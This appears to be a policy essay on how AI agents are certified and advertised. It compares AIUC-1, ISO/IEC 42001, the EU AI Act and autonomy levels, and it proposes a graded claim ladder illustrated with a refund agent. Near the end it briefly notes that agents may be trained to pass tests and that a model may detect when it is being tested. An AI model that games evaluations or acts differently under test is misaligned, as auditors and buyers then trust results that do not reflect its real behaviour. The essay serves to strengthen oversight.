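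AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. One of them, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues for compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their judgments about risk.

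But AIUC's partner insurer would bear most of the loss from a bad certificate. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies, while the partner issues them and would pay the claims. AIUC earns commission, possibly more when losses are low, so a bad certificate could still reduce its income. Its incentive to certify carefully is also weaker for agents whose sellers never buy the insurance. AIUC's reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism.

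AIUC is fairly open about some of this. It disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB, stated that certification doesn't guarantee safety, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

The AI Assurance Levels have links to AIUC. Two of the paper's listed authors work there, and AIUC has helped to fund AVERI. Buyers should know this if either organisation recommends the other's work, but it doesn't show that anyone designed the levels to suit AIUC, whose certificate doesn't use them.

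In October 2026, the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and AIUC launched a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Only a CPA firm can give a SOC 2 opinion, so people who could lose their licences should be doing at least part of the work.

The description of the offering is less careful. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, calls it an "assurance certification", although AIUC had asked the FSB in July not to treat certification and assurance as synonyms. Bramwell also reports that the partners present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. To an accountant, a "review" is the weaker of two services. The wording may be Bramwell's rather than the partners', but readers of an accounting magazine could reasonably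 wonder which service they would be buying.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the STAR registry

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certificate shows that an organisation's system meets the standard. The seller of the refund agent could earn one by assigning responsibility for risks, keeping records and reviewing its procedures, even if the agent paid too many false claims. Sensiba, which sells AIUC-1 audits, also notes that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work.

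The standard has stronger outside supervision than AIUC-1. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors. ISO (2025) has also published a standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. An ISO certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

An accurate advertisement would say that the seller's AI management system, not its agent, is certified. Some auditors enforce this distinction by contract. Sensiba's *Certification Marks, Logos, & Assurance Report Use Guidelines* prohibits clients from using Sensiba's marks in a way that suggests Sensiba certified a product, unless Sensiba has agreed in writing. Clients may use the marks only while their certification is active.

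The Cloud Security Alliance runs the STAR Registry, a public list of companies' security assessments. The registry has long graded assessments by who does them, with self-assessments at level 1 and assessments by outsiders at level 2. Both levels concern the company's security, not an agent's decisions.

Companies on the registry that also hold AIUC-1 certification can now add an AIUC-1 "Trustmark" to their listing. The Cloud Security Alliance says this will make it easier to assess how trustworthy a provider's agents are. The mark will make the certificate easier to find, but it adds no new evidence about the agents.

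### Conformity marking under the EU AI Act

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover an agent by assessing the organisation that builds it, whereas the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment of each high-risk AI system. That requirement takes effect on the same dates as the Act's logging rules, beginning in December 2027 with listed uses such as recruitment. Fini, which sells customer-service agents, argues that AIUC-1 differs from all three because it certifies the agent as a product, but this wrongly groups the AI Act with the schemes that assess organisations.

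According to Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline*, a company must complete the assessment and register the system before it can enter the EU market. The company then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The mark has no grades. For most of the listed uses, the company does the assessment itself, so a CE mark on AI software will often be a self-declaration backed by legal penalties. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

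The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so its seller couldn't use the mark to show compliance with the AI Act. The seller might still be tempted to advertise the agent as "EU AI Act compliant". That claim could be true mainly because the Act places few requirements on such an agent, but a shop owner would probably take it as a sign of thorough checks.

### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. From the least autonomous agent to the most, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability.

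Suppose the refund agent asks a staff member to approve each payment. The staff member is an approver, so the agent is at level 4. If the seller removes the approval step and leaves staff only a way to stop the agent, it moves up to level 5, although nobody has tested anything and the agent has lost a safeguard.

An agent's autonomy level measures only its independence, but a buyer could use it to decide how much evidence to demand. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that would set the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would need evidence about the agent's behaviour to issue one.

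AIUC's proposed definition of autonomy adds the range, duration, reversibility and possible consequences of the agent's actions. By that definition, an agent that pays $500 refunds without approval is more autonomous than one that drafts replies without approval, because a shop may never get the $500 back. This definition is a better guide to risk, but it still doesn't measure how well anyone has tested the agent.

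### AGILAB's list of forbidden words

The closest existing example of rules for wording covers a single software project, AGILAB. This tool from the French technology company Thales runs data and AI workflows and records what happened so that others can check it. Its *Evidence Claims Policy* lists the claims the project may make in its documents, demonstrations and badges, and the support each one requires. For example, the project may say that AGILAB "records reproducibility evidence" only if the software writes a record of the run. The policy also lists phrases to avoid and what to write instead.

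| Avoid | Write instead |
|---|---|
| "certified" | "supported by local tests, release proof, or published artifacts" |
| "tamper-proof" | "tamper-evident", and only if a supplied tool rechecks the files' fingerprints |
| "full audit trail" | "bounded evidence trail for the documented AGILAB workflow" |
| "regulator-ready" | "reviewable by operators and auditors as engineering evidence" |

Developers must update the policy in the same change as the feature that supports a new claim and keep planned features out of badges. The project has reserved an error code, AGI_VERIFY_UNSUPPORTED_CLAIM, for public claims that are broader than their evidence, so developers can report and fix an exaggerated claim like any other software fault.

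The replacements are accurate, but few shop owners would know what a "bounded evidence trail" is. The policy is also voluntary and doesn't rank the permitted claims. It forbids "production-grade governance", yet describes one of AGILAB's own components as "stable, production-grade".

### What the schemes leave out

| Scheme | What it grades or certifies | Who checks, and with what access | How long the result lasts | Wording or mark |
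|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Confidence in an audit of a frontier developer | Outside auditors, with access that grows at each level | A short time at AAL-1; under continuous monitoring at AAL-3 and AAL-4 | AAL-1 to AAL-4, with a written conclusion |
| AIUC-1 | An agent; pass or fail | AIUC tests the agent; an accredited auditor sees code, configuration and logs | 12 months, with tests every three months | "AIUC-1 certified" |
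| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system; pass or fail | An accredited certifier, using records and interviews | Normally three years, with yearly checks | A certificate for the management system |
| STAR Registry | A company's security | The company at level 1, outsiders at level 2 | Depends on the assessment | A listing, with an AIUC-1 Trustmark if earned |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system; pass or fail | Usually the company itself, with full access | Until a substantial modification, or until any outside certificate expires | CE mark |
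| Autonomy levels | An agent's independence | Nobody has to check | Until the design changes | Levels 1 to 5 |
| AGILAB policy | Individual claims about one tool | The project itself | While the support exists | Listed phrases only |

Only the AI Assurance Levels grade the strength of the evidence in any detail, and they leave out most sellers of agents. AIUC-1 covers those sellers but has a single grade. A seller that can't afford the full certificate has no recognised phrase for an agent that has passed a month of outside tests, and one that has gone well beyond the requirements has no stronger phrase to use. Both may instead call their agents "enterprise-ready", a term anyone can use.

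The badges also reveal little about scope, so a buyer has to know to ask for the fuller reports.

Apart from AGILAB's policy, these schemes mostly control their own names and marks. AIUC can object if an uncertified seller writes "AIUC-1 certified", but the certificate gives it no power over "audited" or "production-ready". A certified seller could put either phrase beside a genuine badge, and many buyers would assume the badge covered that claim too.

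## What would a claim ladder for AI agents look like, and what could go wrong?

A claim ladder could give sellers of AI agents something between AIUC-1's single grade and words that anyone can use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a September working draft for banks, comes closest to proposing one. It describes a "profile" of what a particular agent may do, where, with how much independence and under what controls.

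Each profile has one of three levels. For an "asserted" profile, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests, and may claim only "This is what we believe we have deployed". For a "validated" profile, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. For a "verified" profile, a qualified outside assessor runs the same tests. The structure is sensible, but "validated" and "verified" sound so similar that a shop owner would have to guess which was stronger.

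### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is the author's own illustration, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. Its wording makes clear who did the checking.

| Permitted wording | Minimum evidence | Examiner | Required scope statement | Expiry | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tested by the developer" (1 of 3) | A test plan written in advance, and the results of every run | The seller's staff, or contractors it directs | The exact claim; version, model, tools and limits; use; dates; numbers of runs and failures | Three months, or any change to the model, tools or permissions | Contrary evidence, missing records or an undisclosed change |
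| "Independently reviewed" (2 of 3) | All of the above; the examiner also questions the developers, compares results with logs, reruns a sample of tests and finds no sign that the claim is false | A registered outside firm that did not help design the agent or its controls | All of the above, plus the examiner's name and what the review left out | The same | All of the above, or a hidden conflict of interest |
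| "Independently audited" (3 of 3) | All of the above; the examiner also runs its own tests and attacks, checks the period's actions against records the agent doesn't write, and concludes that the claim is true | An accredited firm that is liable for a false report | All of the above, plus a link to the full opinion | The same, but retests can renew it three times before a new audit | All of the above, or the examiner's loss of accreditation |

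A seller would have to attach each of these phrases to a claim that an examiner can check, such as "no card refund above $100 without a staff member's approval", and could use the phrase only if the result was favourable. Accountants' clients can call their accounts "audited" even after an unfavourable opinion, but a shop owner who sees an agent described that way on a web page will assume that it passed.

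All three phrases expire after the same period, three months, because test results don't stay accurate for longer when an outsider collects them. Three months is a guess based on how often sellers change their agents. Hsu and colleagues use one month in their examples.

The ladder ranks how much a buyer must take on trust from the seller, not how much testing anyone did. A developer that ran 30,000 tests may know more about its agent than a reviewer who reran 50, so the scope statement has to include the numbers of runs and failures.

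### A separate scale for "production-ready"

"Production-ready" would need its own scale, tied to a named use. For example, an agent might be "in development" until it serves real customers, "in pilot" while its operating record is short, and "production-ready" for that use after six months of live work at the advertised volume, with somebody checking for errors throughout.

The seller would have to publish the record beside the phrase, such as "Production-ready for card refunds up to $100 in clothes shops: 40 shops since March 2026, 60,000 refunds, 45 found wrong." An agent could earn this phrase without an outside audit, or pass an audit in its first month, so a buyer should read both the production claim and the audit claim.

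### The refund agent passes an audit and then changes

In September, the seller of the refund agent writes a test plan and tests version 4.2 on 3,000 invented requests. The agent pays no refund above $100 without approval, so the seller may write "tested by the developer". An outside firm then questions the developers, compares the results with the logs and reruns 200 of the requests, and the seller raises the claim to "independently reviewed".

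For the audit, an accredited firm checks every card refund in the payment provider's October records against an approval log that the agent can't alter. The firm also spends two weeks trying to trick the agent. Hsu and colleagues suggest also testing whether staff read what they approve. The examiner slips in harmless but wrong proposals, blocks them before they take effect, and counts how many the staff catch.

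The agent passes, and the seller writes: "Independently audited (3 of 3): no card refund above $100 without staff approval. Version 4.2, clothes shops, October 2026. Valid until 31 January 2027." The claim covers only shops that use the audited settings.

On 10 November, the seller replaces the language model and adds a tool for issuing store credit.

| Wording | For the new version | What restores it |
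|---|---|---|
| "Tested by the developer" | Lost | A full rerun of the test plan, with new tests of store credit |
| "Independently reviewed" | Lost | The rerun, plus a new review of its results |
| "Independently audited" | Lost | New attacks on the model and the tool, and a month of independent records for card refunds and store credit |
| "Production-ready" for card refunds | Falls to "in pilot" | Six months of live work with the new model |
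| "Production-ready" for store credit | Never earned | An operating record of its own |

The seller can no longer use even the weakest phrase for the new version, because it tested a different agent. It could keep version 4.2 running for shops that want the audited agent. If the seller had added the tool without changing the model, shops that left the tool off could have kept the claim.

These rules would be hard on sellers that update often. If a seller changes its model every eight weeks and a new audit takes six, it can call its current version "audited" for only two weeks in eight. Some sellers would postpone updates to keep the label, including updates that fix security faults. The scheme should allow urgent fixes under a procedure the auditor has approved in advance, as the EU's security certificates do. The hardest rule to write may be the one that decides which changes need a full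 new evaluation and which need only a limited retest, and Hsu and colleagues leave that open.

### How many clean runs does a claim need?

Suppose the seller wants to claim that the agent pays the wrong amount less than once in 10,000 refunds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, n clean runs rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

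(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on computer networks, uses statisticians' rule of three to estimate that supporting a claim of less than 1% damage takes a few hundred runs in each condition.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate they can't rule out |
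|---|---|
| 10 | 26%, or about 1 in 4 |
| 59 | 5%, or 1 in 20 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows use the exact formula, because the approximation is poor for small numbers. They come from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), which criticises the practice of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber's company sells software that controls agents' actions, but their arithmetic is right. After ten clean runs, we still can't tell an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. The 26% is an upper limit on the failure rate, not the chance that the next run will fail.

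The claim of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean runs. A shop with 20 refunds a day would take four years to collect them, while 40 such shops could do it in 38 days. If one run failed, the 30,000 runs would support only a claim of about 1 in 6,300, and the seller would need about 47,000 runs to keep its original claim.

Even at 1 in 10,000, a company with 20,000 refunds a day should expect two wrong ones daily.

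Current agents can fall far short of such rates on hard tasks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in business software, Claude Opus 5 passed 121 of 165 safety checks, or 73%. Benchmark tasks aren't a random sample of ordinary work, so the failure rate in real use may be different. Still, the result suggests that sellers should prefer claims about limits that other software enforces. For example, if the payment system rejects any unapproved refund above $100, a claim about that limit depends much less on the model's judgment.

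### When 30,000 clean runs prove much less

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent and representative of real use. If the seller ran the same 300 scripts 100 times each, and the agent handled each script the same way every time, the 30,000 runs would provide no more evidence than 300. The seller could then rule out only failure rates above about 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% that 30,000 independent runs would support.

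Human approval also makes a clean record harder to interpret. Taneja and Weber point out that if staff rejected the agent's bad proposals, the record is evidence about the staff and doesn't show how often the agent would fail once the seller removed the approval step.

A seller could also repeat the test until it got a clean record. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck each time. The illustrative ladder therefore requires the seller to write its test plan in advance and report every run.

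Fraudsters choose their requests deliberately, so a false story that comes up once in a million conversations with honest customers can become common overnight if it works and somebody posts it online. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits until after certification, so a scheme needs continued monitoring and the power to revoke certification.

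The number of attempts matters too. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. In one example, the agent fails all ten tests at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. A fraudster who can return to a half-successful conversation would probably gain a similar advantage over the refund agent.

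Those results also depend on the agent being no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't establish.

After an update, a quick retest would catch a large decline but could easily miss a small one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that researchers need about 9 runs of a benchmark per agent to detect a difference of two percentage points, and 36 to detect a difference of one. Even a one-point difference is 100 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

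For these reasons, a seller should normally publish the record itself, such as "no failures in 3,000 requests chosen at random from October's refunds", and leave out the failure rate it hopes the record implies.

### Who would enforce the words?

| Route | Whom it binds | What can happen after a false claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and procurement | A seller whose customer insists on it | Damages, a refund or a lost contract | Small shops can rarely negotiate |
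| Licensed trademark | Anyone who uses the mark | The owner withdraws the licence or sues | Ordinary words such as "audited" stay free |
| Industry code | Companies that join | Correction, bad publicity or expulsion | The worst sellers stay out |
| Advertising law | Every advertiser | Orders and sometimes penalties | Usually comes after buyers lose money |
| Statute | Every seller it covers | Fines or prosecution | Slow to pass and slow to change |

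Contracts are the quickest place to start. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiered certification for AI and points to SOC 2, which companies adopted because business customers began to require it, even though no law did. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do the same by requiring audits when they buy frontier AI. In a contract for the refund agent, the seller could guarantee the agent's scope statement, promise to report changes within a few days, and return the fees if the statement proved false. A shop owner can't demand such terms, but might benefit if a large retailer did.

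The owner of the badge's trademark could use the licence to make sellers follow the ladder's wording rules in all their advertising, so that a seller couldn't put an unsupported "production-ready" beside a genuine badge. An industry code could impose the same rule on its members, though probably with weaker penalties.

A widely used ladder would also make advertising law easier to apply. If most sellers followed a published definition of "reviewed", a regulator could use that definition as evidence of what buyers expect.

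Legislators have focused on who may check AI rather than on which words sellers may use. At the end of August, California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill sponsored by the policy group Fathom (2026). Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes a voluntary scheme in which independent bodies would investigate safety claims, and reports that the bill went to the governor for signature. The state would certify these bodies by 2028, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). In July, Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on independent verification. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* surveys these and other American plans from legislators, the executive branch and industry.

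A promise of independent checks means little without definitions. In September, large AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct.

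Whichever route a scheme takes, somebody also has to supervise the examiners. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an examiner's accreditation, modelled on the US body that regulates the auditors of public companies. They also want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient examiner.

### Objections that good design can mostly meet

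A single grade can hide several risks. An agent might have excellent payment limits but handle personal data carelessly. Hsu and colleagues assign separate levels to the evidence on the agent's independence, setting, permitted actions and controls, and use the lowest of the four as the overall level.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies a similar rule to the stages of a system's life. If the examiners lack the access they need at any stage, the whole system gets the lowest rating, so a company can't improve its grade by withholding evidence.

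Sellers could respond to such rules by leaving weak areas off the list, so a scheme would have to set the list for each type of agent. For refund agents, it might cover payment limits, fraud and personal data. The illustrative ladder has no overall grade, so the seller would show a separate result for each area: "payment limits: audited; fraud: tested by the developer; personal data: not tested".

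Standards can also come too early. Hsu and colleagues ask whether agents will develop so quickly that their own approach becomes obsolete. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that a scheme can begin with what people can measure now and revise its thresholds regularly. This is a good reply if the scheme fixes only the stable parts, such as who did the checking and what the seller must disclose, and puts test methods in dated editions. Before anyone relies on their vocabulary, Hsu and colleagues plan a useful trial in which two institutions describe the same agent and see whether they choose the same words.

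*Pearson v. Shalala* limits how the government can restrict commercial speech, so it matters mainly if an American government agency runs the ladder. The agency could respect those limits by allowing the term "production-ready" and requiring a disclosure beside it, such as "No outside examiner has tested this agent."

### Objections that remain

Even an accurate label can reassure people too much. Desai warns that customers may mistake narrow findings for a broad endorsement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, goes further, warning that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Bogen and colleagues cite a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change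 employers' behaviour much.

The best reply is to put the scope and expiry date beside each label. That should help, but shoppers in the food-label experiments still treated a grade for evidence as a grade for the product. The scheme's designers should test the labels on shop owners before launch, and change or drop any that make people trust untested parts of the agent.

Costs will favour large companies to some extent. Stan reports that one METR investigation, into a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models. OpenAI paid for the credits it used. An audit of a refund agent should cost far less, but examiners who need an AI company's credits have a reason not to upset that company.

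Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the cost objection with a cheap lowest tier, based on evidence that many responsible companies already collect. Hsu and colleagues suggest a way to make the upper tiers cheaper too: an outside assessor could verify a platform's controls once, and that assessment could count for every agent built on the platform. But a single mistake about the platform would then undermine the claims about all those agents. And if large customers come to insist on "audited", a small seller with a good agent but only a lowest-tier label will still lose the sale.

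Sellers will also train their agents to pass whatever test earns the label. An examiner can make this harder by using hidden scenarios that change regularly, as Hsu and colleagues propose for comparisons between institutions. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. Neither step helps much if the model detects the test. Payment records from real shops are harder to game, which is a good reason to require an operating record as well as test results. However, a new agent won't have an operating record.

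The ladder's biggest weakness is that sellers can use other words, such as "battle-tested", which a trademark owner can't control and an advertising regulator would have to challenge one by one. The best reply is that buyers will notice when a seller avoids the standard phrases, but this works only if most good sellers use the ladder. Otherwise, a seller without a label could simply be a good one that didn't need it. If most good sellers did use the ladder, a shop owner who read "battle-tested" could reasonably ask why the seller hadn't at least written "tested by the developer".
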